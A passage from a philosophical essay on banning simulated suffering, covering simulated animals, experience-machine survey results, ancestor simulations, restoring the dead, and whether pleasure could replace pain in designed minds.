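Behaviour is the difficult case, because pain affects what animals do. A program can easily skip the pain of a gazelle that is about to die, because the gazelle has no later behaviour to simulate. A gazelle that escapes with a torn flank may limp for weeks and avoid the water hole where the lion caught it. The program must reproduce this behaviour accurately without running whatever process in the gazelle's brain amounts to suffering.

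An experiment by the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, which Dennett describes, gives an idea of how much detail this might require. Hens that could choose between a wire-floored cage and one with litter to scratch in preferred the litter, even when the cage was so small that they could hardly turn round. Dawkins then put food and water only in the wire cage, and made the hens jump or push through a curtain to move between the two. They still went to the wire cage to feed, but spent hardly any time in the litter. An accurate copy of a hen would therefore have to make the same trade-offs as a real one, as well as flinch at the right times. Weighing discomfort against other wants may be a large part of what pain does in a real animal.

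Whether the feeling can be removed while the behaviour stays the same depends on what suffering is. Dennett thinks a creature suffers when circumstances thwart its desires and plans, and he rejects the idea that suffering is an indescribable inner quality. He asks why the crushed hopes of a "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience, should matter less than anybody else's. On this view, a simulated elephant with all of a real elephant's desires would suffer when they were frustrated, and there would be no separate feeling for engineers to remove. Philosophers who think experience is something more than such processes can more easily imagine keeping the behaviour and removing the pain.

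Engineers could also produce the same behaviour by having one program control all the animals on a simulated savannah, predicting what each would do without giving it a mind of its own, just as a novelist can describe a wounded soldier convincingly without being wounded. Tourists would probably accept rough predictions, but a biologist studying how panic spreads through a herd might need predictions so precise that only a working model of each animal's brain could supply them. The more accurate the behaviour has to be, the harder it may be to avoid the suffering.

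Robot animals pose a similar problem. Tomasik thinks they would probably suffer to some degree in order to get around in the world, although better algorithms might reduce this. Without predators or competition for food, they could manage with less intelligence and emotion than real animals. But a gazelle with nothing to fear doesn't behave like a wild gazelle, so a robot gazelle would have to act afraid.

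### The experience machine

The best-known evidence that people value reality for its own sake comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes his imagined machine, which could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being in love. Once inside, they would forget choosing to enter. Nozick's 1974 version offers two years at a time, and his 1989 version lasts for life. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

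Most people refuse the offer. Refusing would make little sense if only experiences mattered to them, so many philosophers concluded that people also value contact with reality. The argument is mainly an objection to hedonism, but it matters here because someone who values reality might prefer a real savannah to an imitation that gives everyone the same experiences, while a strict hedonist has no reason to.

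Felipe De Brigard tested whether people were choosing reality or just the life they already had. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door, tells the householder that their entire life has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers compared De Brigard's results with his own in a table that also includes tests by Smith and by Hindriks and Douven.

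| Choice | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | Weijers | 84% chose reality |
| Enter the machine, in a shorter description | Hindriks and Douven | 71% chose reality |
| Leave the machine for life in a maximum-security prison | De Brigard | 13% chose reality |
| Leave the machine for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | De Brigard | About half chose reality |
| Leave the machine for a real life quite unlike the present one | De Brigard | 59% stayed in the machine |
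| A similar choice, put to a more varied group in two countries | Smith | 71% stayed in the machine |
| Decide what is best for a stranger who has spent half of life in the machine | Weijers | 55% chose the machine |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the 13 per cent as the result of reversing Nozick's choice. But that is only three of 24 participants, and they were choosing between their familiar life and a prison. Many people who value reality would still not choose it if it meant living in prison. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the participants turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

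*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) attributes such answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People value a possible gain only about half as much as they value avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10 per cent swapped when offered the chance. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that risk aversion may also affect people's choices about the machine.

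Another explanation is that people don't want to lose their friends and loved ones, who may not exist outside the machine. Smith criticised De Brigard's scenarios for treating relationships differently from Nozick's, and Weijers accepts that this difference may have exaggerated the apparent bias. People who stay for their friends aren't obviously rejecting reality, particularly if the friends are conscious too.

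Weijers designed the question about a stranger to reduce these distortions. In an earlier version, the stranger still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and about 60 per cent of 124 students favoured the machine. In the later version, the stranger only felt as if they were making decisions, and 55 per cent favoured the machine. Weijers concludes that this fairer test gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

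Many participants also failed to accept the terms of the thought experiment. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine ignored one of its conditions, for example by worrying about something the description had ruled out. Löhr found this and similar failures of imagination among 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose reality.

People choose reality far more often when they don't have to give up anything for it. Rowland asked participants to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, only one of them in touch with reality, and more than 90 per cent favoured that one. They could not answer that the lives were equally good, so even a slight preference for reality would have determined their answer. Together, the experiments suggest that most people want reality when everything else is equal, but that many will give it up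 for comfort, familiarity or company.

Hindriks and Douven's other experiment is closer to the proposed ban. They replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive, and 53 per cent of participants accepted it, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. A ban on suffering would likewise change what the inhabitants of a simulated world felt but not their surroundings. Almost half of the participants still didn't choose the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the issue is whether feelings suit the circumstances, so some of these people may have wanted to feel sad about sad things.

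None of these experiments tested whether people would still choose reality if it caused someone else pain. A person might reject a comfortable illusion for themselves but still be unwilling to make an animal suffer for the sake of authenticity.

### Preserving suffering creatures and creating them

The wish for contact with reality concerns how one's own life relates to the world, so it gives no obvious reason to make the world more painful. People who want to know the truth about a disease don't want more people to catch it, and someone living in a world without suffering could be fully in touch with that world.

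The wish to be in touch with reality gives people a reason to want conscious companions. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think he would be better off if the love were real. They would presumably also think that someone whose simulated friends felt nothing would be better off with friends who had feelings. Such friends might well be able to suffer. But being in touch with reality requires only that a friend who screams really be in pain, not that anyone cause the friend pain.

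Respect for nature also applies more readily to animals that already exist. Dennett would be unhappy to learn that the bears had left his woods, which is a reason to keep bears in Maine but not to put them on a thousand other planets. The ancestry he cares about connects living animals to a long history that a newly written program lacks. Hettinger's respect for the way nature trades one value against another is hard to extend to a designed world, where engineers would choose how much pain to trade for how much beauty.

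Philosophers have long disagreed about whether humans should intervene in existing predation, and Cowen's *Policing Nature* (2003) found no clear resolution in earlier work. Leaving a fox to hunt a rabbit can reflect humility about a system that nobody designed. Creating both animals so that the hunt can take place is harder to defend, because whoever creates them is responsible for the whole arrangement.

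Some people want to create new living worlds. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who wrote in *The Millennial Project* (1994) that refusing to spread life to other stars would be a terrible crime. But the transformation Savage describes there consists of soil, grass, flowers and forests, which settlers could establish without introducing any animals that suffer. A ban on suffering would take something from Savage's followers only if they thought a living world had to include such animals.

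The strongest case for creating suffering comes from someone who values complete ecosystems, thinks more of them are better, and regards a detailed simulation as an ecosystem. This person would lose something whenever the ban prevented a simulation with painful predation. People who want to re-create particular human lives may have a similar complaint, with the added difficulty that they care about specific individuals.

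### How many people would object, and what they might accept

A strict realism requirement is probably rare among growth-oriented people. Hedonists have no reason to impose one. Objective list theorists may value knowledge, friendship and real achievements, but a world can contain all of these without agony. Deep ecologists are more likely to accept natural suffering, but many don't want to fill the universe. Tomasik expects environmentalists to ask settlers to leave alien habitats alone. To object to the ban on these grounds, a person must want new worlds, count simulations as real and insist that their inhabitants suffer. Far fewer people are likely to hold all three of these views than any one of them.

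People's dislike of artificial bliss doesn't show that the requirement is common. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that produced constant pleasure and no other experiences. Only 5.3 per cent thought this future was good and that people should try to achieve it. But a civilisation that banned suffering computations could still have landscapes, discoveries and love affairs, so someone could consistently reject Inglis's machine and accept the ban.

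People who do hold the requirement will often accept a compromise. Dennett said that robots would not *entirely* compensate him, which allows for partial compensation. A person who mainly values diversity would want some examples of each kind of ecosystem, but would gain much less from the billionth copy than from the first. The parties could leave Earth's existing wilderness alone, use painless imitations everywhere else, and perhaps permit a few fully realistic simulations.

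Even one such simulation could contain an enormous amount of suffering, since most of its animals would be small, numerous and short-lived. Suffering reducers willing to weigh one good against another might still accept it if the alternative were a billion simulations of the same size. Those with a lexical view might accept it too, if they were sure the alternative was worse, but they would keep looking for a way to eliminate the remaining simulation.

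## Simulations of human history

People willing to give up simulations of suffering wildlife might still want to re-create the human past, and a faithful re-creation would include its famines, plagues and wars. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) calls a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind an ancestor simulation. He assumes that a sufficiently detailed computer model of a human brain would be conscious, so the simulated people would be too.

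Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of those that can run them choose to run many, or we are almost certainly living in one. If many civilisations ran them in large numbers, simulated people would vastly outnumber the originals, and we would have no reason to think we were among the originals.

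Bostrom speculates that advanced civilisations might choose not to run simulations of human history, and one possible reason is that they all come to recognise an ethical prohibition because of the suffering the inhabitants would undergo. Such civilisations would have adopted much of the proposed ban without being offered anything in return. But Bostrom then questions this idea, arguing that it isn't clear from our present point of view that creating a human race is immoral, and that we tend to see the existence of our own as having "great ethical value".

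Bostrom points out that even a ban nearly everyone accepted would need enforcing. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that humans will prevent their widespread use by universally enforcing a ban. That ban would cover happy simulations as well as miserable ones, so a narrower ban might meet less resistance.

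### The argument from the value of human history

Bostrom says only that creating a human race is not clearly wrong, but his remark suggests a bolder argument. Suppose human history was worth having despite its suffering, a simulated history is worth as much as the original, and the values of separate histories add up. A second run would then add as much value as the first, and so would a billionth. Every faithful run would include the suffering, so a ban on suffering computations would forbid them all, and growth-oriented people would lose all that value.

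Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed to simulate human history assumes that about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, or 5 trillion years of life in total. Suppose the average year contained 2 units of happiness and other goods and 1 unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian would value all of history at 5 trillion units. Anyone who thinks it takes more than 2 units of good to outweigh 1 unit of suffering would give it a negative value and have no reason to repeat it.

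Computing power would hardly limit the number of runs. Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human history would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. Even at the higher cost, one history would take a millionth of a second, and the machine could run about 3 × 10^13 of them in a year. (The factors Bostrom multiplies actually give a range about fifteen times higher, which would reduce the yearly number to about 2 × 10^12. He allows for errors of several orders of magnitude.)

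If people spent only one hour in a thousand in severe pain, each run would contain 5 billion years of it, and a year of continuous runs on one planetary computer would contain about 1.5 × 10^23 years. Giving up a million histories would free that computer for one second. Saving so little computing time is a poor reason for the ban, but preventing this much suffering is a very strong one.

### Happier lives for the same computing power

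The philosopher David Pearce, who wants technology to abolish suffering, considers a version of this argument on his website, HedWeb. Most people value life despite its troubles, so future simulators might accept the nastiness of a world like ours for the sake of its blessings. Pearce replies that unless their computers were infinite, the simulators could use the same machine to run a paradise instead, which is a version of the earlier argument from waste.

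Suppose a year in a well-designed paradise is worth 10 units. In the microsecond the computer takes to simulate human history, which is worth 5 trillion units, it could instead simulate 5 trillion years of paradise, worth 50 trillion. Simulating history would produce 45 trillion fewer units, so a classical utilitarian gives up nothing by promising not to do it.

Pearce's reply is less effective against people who don't try to maximise a total. Someone might want one complete history to exist as a monument. Simulating it would use only one part in 3 × 10^13 of the computer's yearly output, which a person who already had all the paradises they wanted would hardly miss. The ban would deprive this person of the monument, and the computing power it freed would not make up for the loss.

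Pearce also thinks ancestor simulations sound attractive only when described blandly. He asks whether our descendants would likely re-create Auschwitz, slavery and witch-burning. He says nobody would choose to repeat their last toothache, let alone all the suffering in history. He expects more intelligent beings to have more empathy, and finds it inconceivable that anyone who understood what it was like to be burned alive would create that experience again. He thinks our belief that existing life is worthwhile is partly an inherited bias towards the status quo.

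Jenkins (2006) forecasts the opposite in *Historical Simulations*. He thinks a future society will very likely have the means and motivation to create many completely realistic historical simulations, and will overcome any ethical or legal obstacles. Pearce's forecast depends heavily on the link between intelligence and empathy, which is far from certain. But Pearce is describing a civilisation that has already abolished its own suffering, and it would be odd for such a civilisation to bring suffering back for entertainment. If growth-oriented people build one, they will give up very little by promising not to simulate the suffering of the past.

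### What a second run would add

The argument from the value of history also assumes that a repeated life is worth as much as a new one. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, tests this with a thought experiment. Alice and many other people are 21 and dying, but there is just time to scan their brains. Programmers can then give each of them one simulated life, or give Alice the same life over and over. The simulations are isolated, so no copy of Alice learns about the others, and all the lives are equally good.

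If the value of each life adds up, a billion identical lives for Alice are as good as one life each for a billion people. The identical lives would also take fewer resources to create, because the programmers would need only one brain scan. Kent finds it hard to believe that the two outcomes are equally good. He describes a weaker view, on which repeating Alice's life is worth less than creating new lives, and a stronger one, on which repeating it adds no value. He intends the example to cover whole communities living through many generations, so it applies to human history too.

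Small differences between the copies would add little value. If one copy of Alice briefly saw a slightly different shade of red, that would hardly make her life a valuable addition to the universe. So people who see little value in an exact rerun of history should also see little value in one where a few people wear different hats.

Kent discusses lives that are good overall, but the same question arises about pain. If repeating an agony makes the world no worse and repeating a joy makes it no better, suffering reducers have no reason to ban an exact rerun, and growth-oriented people have no reason to run one. If repeated agony counts in full but repeated joy doesn't, a rerun makes the world worse, and both sides should want to prevent it. If both count in full, the rerun is still worse than a paradise. None of these views gives a classical utilitarian a reason to object to the ban.

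*Law without law* (2017) defends the more radical position that a closed simulation, one that runs without outside interference, only displays a world and does not bring it into existence. Running even a simulation of torture would then be no worse than watching a documentary about a war. Few supporters of the ban would accept this, and it would not help the argument for reruns either, because such a simulation would create no happy lives.

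In practice no one could repeat history exactly, since most of the details are lost. The simulated past would contain many people who never lived, and their lives would be new. But the more the simulation departs from the real past, the less reason there is to include historical plagues, because simulators already inventing people could invent happier ones.

### Accepting the past and choosing it

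Many people are glad that they exist, but almost none of them would exist if history had gone much better, because different couples would have met and had different children. In *History and Persons*, Kahane asks whether people who are glad to exist must also be glad, on balance, that history's horrors happened. He thinks he would almost certainly not have been born without the Holocaust, but he would still prefer a history in which it had not happened.

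His solution is to make the gladness conditional. Given that the horrors happened, we can be glad that some later accidents led to us. Only people looking back can take this attitude. When people are deciding whether to start a simulation, no horrors have happened inside it yet, so conditional gladness gives them no reason to cause any.

Kahane discusses the philosopher Robert Adams, who resists wishing that past evils had never happened, because the people we love would not exist without them. Adams believes that genuine love for a person involves being glad without reservation that the person exists. Even if he is right, a man who is glad that his wife exists has no obvious reason to want a copy of her, let alone to want a world war repeated to produce one.

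Kahane compares our history with better ones, so his argument doesn't show that history was bad overall. A person can prefer a better history to ours and still prefer ours to an empty universe. The argument from history's value would hold if simulators had to choose between repeating history and running nothing, but they have many other options. Kahane says it would be bizarre to regret that the Allies never kidnapped Hitler and replaced him with Charlie Chaplin, because this was never a realistic possibility, but a simulator could arrange it.

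A rerun might also leave out much of what growth-oriented people value in human history. They hope its hardships will lead to a long and flourishing future. Bostrom suggests that simulators might stop a simulation when its inhabitants are about to become an advanced civilisation, because simulating such a civilisation could take too many computing resources. Jenkins expects historical simulations to end when the technology for making them first becomes widely available, which he puts at about 2050. The inhabitants would then go through the plagues and the world wars without reaching the flourishing future. Someone who thinks our history is worthwhile because of where it may lead could consistently think the shortened version is not worthwhile.

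### Historical knowledge

People might have more specific reasons for simulating the past. In *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006), a message announcing his paper, Jenkins lists historical research, "reflective nostalgia", testing new forms of artificial intelligence, and keeping a backup of civilisation in dangerous times. Research is harder to do without suffering, but a backup need not involve any, because the owners could store it without running it, as people do with most backups.

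Historians cannot repeat the summer of 1914 to find out what caused the First World War. Greene explains in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that simulators could simulate it a vast number of times with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. If war broke out nearly every time, even when the assassin in Sarajevo missed, the assassination would seem a less important cause.

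Philosophers disagree about whether this research requires conscious people. Pearce suggests that simulators could model what their ancestors did without creating their feelings, much as meteorologists model a storm without producing rain. Greene replies, in effect, that simulated people will behave like real ones only if their computations nearly match those of a human mind, and that such computations would probably be conscious. Bostrom also considers "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail to fool the fully simulated people around them, but says it is unclear how much less computation they would need.

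As with simulated animals, the answer probably depends on how accurate the behaviour has to be. A historian studying grain prices could use rough statistical models of farmers. A historian studying whether the German emperor would have backed down might need a detailed model of the emperor and a few dozen ministers, but not of every peasant in Europe. That would reduce the number of possible sufferers from billions to dozens.

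Saad describes a project that would be harder to run without suffering. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped our moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. To investigate this, researchers could simulate evolution under many different conditions and see whether the resulting creatures came to hold different moral beliefs. If pain influences those beliefs, creatures that feel no pain would be poor subjects. A civilisation could therefore cause great suffering in testing its moral beliefs, including the belief that suffering is bad.

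Growth-oriented people who value knowledge would lose something if the ban stopped simulations of human history, but how much is uncertain. Bostrom suggests that far more intelligent beings might learn almost nothing from ancestor simulations. Saad points out that even such beings would have limited computing power, and might need simulations to answer questions too complicated to work out exactly.

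### Entertainment

Entertainment is a weaker reason to object to the ban. Greene notes that someone who wants to experience the First World War for fun needs only one simulation, or a few, while a researcher needs very many. But if the pastime became popular, even one simulation per customer would add up to billions.

In a simulated war like the holiday described earlier, most of the soldiers could be background figures without consciousness, and only the few a visitor talks to would need to be convincing. Customers who insist on realism might refuse this substitute, but they would be asking for others to be wounded for their amusement, and many growth-oriented people would reject that demand anyway.

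Nostalgia is a more sympathetic reason to simulate the past. A woman who wants to spend one more evening in her grandmother's kitchen may not be satisfied with an actress. She might want her grandmother to be conscious and to enjoy the visit too. But she probably doesn't want her grandmother to have arthritis, and she has no reason to simulate the famine her grandmother survived as a child. A simulation that left out this suffering would suit them both better than an accurate one.

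Bostrom also raises the possibility that future people will give up recreation because they can get pleasure more easily by stimulating the brain directly. Many growth-oriented people would consider that a loss, but it would further reduce the demand for simulated wars.

### Restoring the dead

The most serious reason for repeating history is to bring back the people who lived in it. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes how a future artificial intelligence might do this. The AI would collect whatever information survived about past people, simulate the whole world they lived in, and fill the gaps with random noise. The simulated people would live through their original lives and then, at death, wake up in a much more interesting world. Turchin and colleagues think one run might be enough if it worked.

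Suppose each of the 100 billion dead received another thousand happy years. That would be 100 trillion years of happiness, twenty times the total years people lived in the history that preceded them. Many people would think this worth reliving an ordinary human life, including its pain. A classical utilitarian could still do better by creating 100 billion new people and giving them the thousand happy years straight away. But someone who wants to help the people who actually died would not regard new people as a substitute. For that person, the ban could be a very large concession.

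An edited simulation might give people who want to simulate history nearly everything they want. A restored soldier should remember the Battle of the Somme, but he may not need to relive it. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent artificial intelligence could switch off people's experiences during intense pain and give them memories of it afterwards. Bostrom mentions the same possibility as a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, in which all memories of suffering are illusions.

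Faithfully rerunning a battle would not answer the objection that a man with false memories of it is not the man who fought in it, because the restored soldier would then remember a simulated battle and not the one in France. If he is the same person as the soldier who died, his memory is already true because he went through the original battle, and making him suffer through it again would not make the memory any truer.

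The practical difficulty is working out which memories to give the man being restored. Nobody recorded what most people felt, and the simulators might not be able to tell how a week of terror changed him without simulating that week. They might also need many attempts to find a history that matched the surviving records, and each failed attempt would contain billions of new people whom nobody was trying to restore. Even a matching history could give him the wrong memories, because people with very different inner lives can leave the same entries in a parish register.

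This problem would become less important as technology improved. People whose brains had been scanned before death, as Alice's was, could resume their lives without a rerun of history. The ban would mainly affect hopes of bringing back people who died before such scans were possible, which includes everyone who has died so far.

### A risk to the simulators

Growth-oriented people may also have a selfish reason not to simulate their ancestors. Greene argues that a civilisation about to run ancestor simulations should conclude that it is probably in one already, because it has just shown that civilisations like itself survive long enough to run them and want to do so. Its own simulators may have programmed the simulation to stop at that point, so that simulations within simulations don't use up their computing power.

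He illustrates this with Margaret, a computer scientist whose program can run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it herself. If Margaret is in one of these simulations, trying to run the program will end her world. Her decision is also evidence about whether she is simulated. If she decides to run it, she is probably one of the millions of simulated Margarets, and if she would never run it, no such simulations exist.

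If this reasoning is sound, a ban might benefit the people who accept it, because even a small chance of ending the world would outweigh a great deal of historical knowledge. But the worry about computing power applies equally to a galaxy full of happy digital minds, which would also take a lot of computation to simulate. Only the point about evidence gives a reason to avoid ancestor simulations in particular, and it applies to happy ones as well as painful ones. The argument is therefore rather speculative, and it supports a broader ban than suffering reducers are asking for.

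### Partial bargains

The two sides could agree on a maximum number of ancestor simulations instead of banning them all or allowing them without limit. This would suit people who want one monument to the past, or one attempt to restore the dead, better than it would suit historians.

But even historians would learn much of what they wanted from fairly few simulations. Suppose the true chance of war in 1914 was 50 per cent. Their estimate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 runs, and by about half a point with 10,000. A cap of 100 would prevent 99 per cent of the suffering in the larger study and still give a useful answer. The cap would be a bigger obstacle to studying rare disasters, because a one-in-10,000 event would probably not happen in 100 runs.

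A cap could also limit how much of history each run covers. Historians studying the outbreak of the First World War need to vary only events from the summer of 1914 onward. If they could prepare the world of June 1914 once and reuse it, each run might involve 1.8 billion people for two months, or about 300 million years of life. Ten thousand such runs would contain less experience than one complete history. But the simulators would have to stop simulating 1.8 billion people at the end of each run, and some growth-oriented people would consider this as bad as killing them.

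Simulators could also remove the worst episodes, but deleting the events themselves would often defeat the purpose. Kahane notes that almost nobody born after 1353 would have existed without the Black Death, so simulators hoping to restore Shakespeare could not leave it out. Greene warns that researchers who modify a simulation risk making it irrelevant to the question they are studying.

Switching off people's experiences during the worst moments would interfere less. If severe pain takes up one hour in a thousand, the simulation could keep 99.9 per cent of its inhabitants' experiences and remove all the severe pain. Suffering reducers whose lexical threshold lies at severe pain would get everything they consider most urgent, though they would still object to the great deal of hunger and grief that remained. A classical utilitarian would gladly make the change even without a ban. Only strict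 realists, and researchers who could not predict what people would have done during the missing hours, would be giving something up.

Either compromise would be hard to enforce. Bostrom mentions a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions a second. If each took up a cubic centimetre, about 32 million of them would fit in a small shipping container, and they could run all of human history in a year, even on the higher of Bostrom's estimates of the computation needed. This leaves out power and cooling, which might be easier for inspectors to notice. A cap would be harder to enforce than a complete ban, because anyone licensed to run one history would already have the software and hardware to run another.

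The parties could reduce this risk by letting a single institute, staffed by both sides, run all the permitted simulations and publish the results. A historian with a question about 1914 could then consult the existing runs, and nobody outside the institute would have a legitimate reason to own the program.

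## Mild suffering and good lives that contain bad moments

A simulation of the past without severe pain would still contain hunger, boredom and grief. Whether running it would break a promise not to run suffering computations depends on what the parties meant by suffering. They could agree to create no experience below hedonic zero (the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant), no life that is bad on the whole, or no extreme suffering.

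A simulated mountaineer might be awake for about 500,000 hours in a long life. On the scale from −100 to +100 that Caviola and colleagues used, 450,000 of those hours average +10. Another 50,000 average −5 and include freezing mornings in a tent, fear on exposed ridges, and grief for a climbing partner who died. She also spends one ten-hour night in a crevasse with a broken leg, at −90. Her good hours add up to 4.5 million points and her bad ones to about −251,000, so her life is very good on balance.

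A ban on bad lives would not change her. A ban on extreme suffering would remove only the night in the crevasse. A ban on bad moments would also remove the cold, the fear and the grief, unless her designers could keep her welfare above zero throughout.

A ban on bad lives and a ban on extreme suffering overlap only partly. An operator could torture someone for a month and still comply with a ban on bad lives by adding forty years of bliss. A ban on extreme suffering would allow a mind that was mildly bored for its whole existence and felt nothing else. The bans could also differ on simulated wildlife. Mogensen quotes an estimate that a lioness might have 20 cubs, a trout 20,000 fry and a cod a million or more. Almost none of the fry survive to breed, and a painful death may outweigh everything else in such a short life. But the fry may be barely conscious when they die, so their lives could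 be bad without being very bad. A ban on bad lives might therefore rule out a realistic simulated ocean that a ban on extreme suffering would permit.

For the ban on bad moments, the parties would also have to decide what counts as one. A climber with numb fingers may be having a wonderful time. A ban that applies to her experience as a whole would allow the numb fingers whenever her delight in the climb outweighs them, while a ban on every unpleasant ingredient would not. The philosopher Michael Brady takes the more permissive side, defining suffering in *Precis of Suffering and Virtue* (2021) as "unpleasantness that we mind". Stonestreet explains in *Suffering and Virtue*, a review of Brady's book, that on this definition people suffer when they want a sensation to stop and also want the whole unpleasant experience to stop. A climber who would like warmer fingers but doesn't mind the discomfort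 as part of the climb is not suffering in this sense.

### Pearce's proposed consensus

Pearce, a negative utilitarian, has suggested that different kinds of utilitarian could agree on a ban on bad moments. In an interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he says that preventing experience below hedonic zero is all that matters ethically. He thinks negative utilitarians can accept very different futures as long as nobody creates any more such experience. Most preference utilitarians, who want beings to get what they prefer, would not object to raising everyone's range of feelings if engineers did it cautiously. Classical utilitarians could fill the space around the inhabited region with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and most other utilitarians would be indifferent. Pearce presents this as a compromise everyone could accept, though it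 is nobody's ideal, and wonders whether he is being too optimistic.

A classical utilitarian would give up very little by accepting the ban, because hedonium contains no pain. A strict maximiser would rather use the mountaineer's computer for hedonium than run her life, with or without the cold. Leaving the inhabited region alone would be a bigger sacrifice, since converting that too would produce more pleasure. Pearce sees it as an advantage of negative utilitarianism that it never obliges anyone to destroy a blissful civilisation to create more pleasure.

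The ban matters more to growth-oriented people who want lives like the mountaineer's. If designers could raise all her bad hours to zero and change nothing else, her life would improve by about 251,000 points, and these people should welcome the ban. The ban would make her life worse only if it also made her good hours less good. She has nine good hours for every bad one, so a loss of about 0.56 points per good hour would cancel the improvement. The ban's effect on her life therefore depends on how much her happiness relies on her hardships.

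### Whether pleasure can do the work of pain

Pearce's answer is to build minds that run on the "gradients of bliss" described earlier. Suppose the mountaineer's feelings ranged from +20 to +80. Freezing fingers might take her from +60 down to +30, and she would put on her gloves to get back to +60. She would respond to the cold and learn from it without ever feeling bad. Pearce himself would edit the genes of living creatures, because he thinks digital computers cannot feel pleasure or pain. He accepts that he may be wrong, and if he is, designers could try the same thing with simulated minds.

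Pearce's favourite evidence is the case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare pair of mutations. According to FARSIGHT's *The Painless Future*, she surprised her doctors by declining anaesthesia for an invasive operation, and described childbirth as "quite enjoyable, really". Pearce says she is never anxious or depressed and worked as a schoolteacher. But other people who feel little pain have rested a hand on a hot stove and noticed only when they smelled burning. Pearce suggests implants that would pull the hand away automatically. These would prevent the burn, but a reflex is a poor substitute for pain when someone must decide whether to keep climbing with an injured ankle.

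A harder problem, also raised by simulated animals, is that a system that behaves exactly as if it were suffering may really be suffering. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* quotes a thought experiment by Len Schubert about a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoys looking after an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys narrowly avoiding injury, it will look for danger. If it enjoys feeling safe, it may neglect an accidental injury. The designer could instead raise all its feelings by the same amount, so that none fell below zero. But if the robot then behaved just as before, yelling for help when hurt, there seems little reason to believe that its pain had gone.

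Reducing Suffering takes this worry seriously because it holds, as Dennett does, that feelings depend on how a mind works, so changing only the numbers would leave the feelings unchanged. For a simple learning program with a fixed lifespan, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best way to behave. A dishonest company could therefore add 100 to every reward in a painful program and announce that none of its rewards were negative. Inspectors would have to look at how the program worked instead of whether its rewards were positive or negative.

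Real changes in design are more promising. Cheerful and gloomy people can do the same jobs, and a mathematics teacher can get good results by entertaining students or by threatening to fail them. Reducing Suffering concludes that a civilisation could probably reduce suffering dramatically but probably not eliminate pain, because some of its systems would always need to respond to bad news much as animals in pain do.

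Studies of learning give some idea of what a purely pleasant design would lose. In early experiments, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. Several researchers have suggested that the rats did so because punishment carries more information when there are only two options. Being told you are wrong also tells you which answer is right. A study with four categories found no difference between positive and negative feedback. If this explanation is correct, punishment worked because of the information it carried, not because it was unpleasant, and designers could supply that information in some other way.

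### What hardship adds to a life

Even if pleasure could serve every practical purpose that pain does, people might think a life without hardship was missing something. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, considers the argument that every good life needs a little pain. According to this argument, a world without pain or sorrow would contain no stories worth reading, and people would not want to live in a world they would not want to read about.

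Yudkowsky objects that the best story and the best life meet different standards, since people don't find their lives emptier because no assassin has ever shot at them. He adds that stories in which everything goes well may be dull because nobody in them has to strive, and striving need not hurt. Readers may also prefer tragedies because the human brain can feel pain more intensely than pleasure, which engineers might change.

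Yudkowsky also considers George Orwell's suggestion that people can imagine happiness only as relief, as when a poor family sits down to a roast goose. He guesses that designers could make every goose as delightful as it would be to someone who had been starving. People born unable to feel pain don't seem to find a shortage of pleasure unbearable, which is some evidence that removing the worst feelings doesn't turn the mildest remaining ones into torture.

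Yet Yudkowsky doesn't want to remove all pain. He prefers what he calls the path of courage, which would eliminate pain that grinds people down and make people stronger, so that the remaining pain was less frightening. There would be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people", and pain would not outweigh pleasure. He worries that deleting large parts of human nature might reduce it to something much simpler, but admits that he may only be afraid of a world so different from ours. Someone who shared his preference could accept bans on bad lives and on extreme suffering without giving anything up, but a ban on bad moments would rule out the heartbreak that his preferred future allows.

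Brady defends hardship more systematically. He argues that pain and remorse are themselves good motives, because they make us notice and repair damage better than any feasible alternative would. He also argues that suffering helps people develop courage, perseverance, humility, compassion and wisdom, and that it holds groups together, for example by showing people how much others care about them. Brady doesn't think all suffering is valuable, and he limits his conclusion to "creatures like us".

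This limit matters because the mountaineer's designers could make her less like us. Humans have few feasible alternatives to pain, but someone designing a mind from scratch might have many more. Much of what Brady values could also survive a ban on bad moments. The rock could be just as steep, so the mountaineer would still need perseverance, and she would still have something to lose because she could train for ten years and fail to reach the summit.

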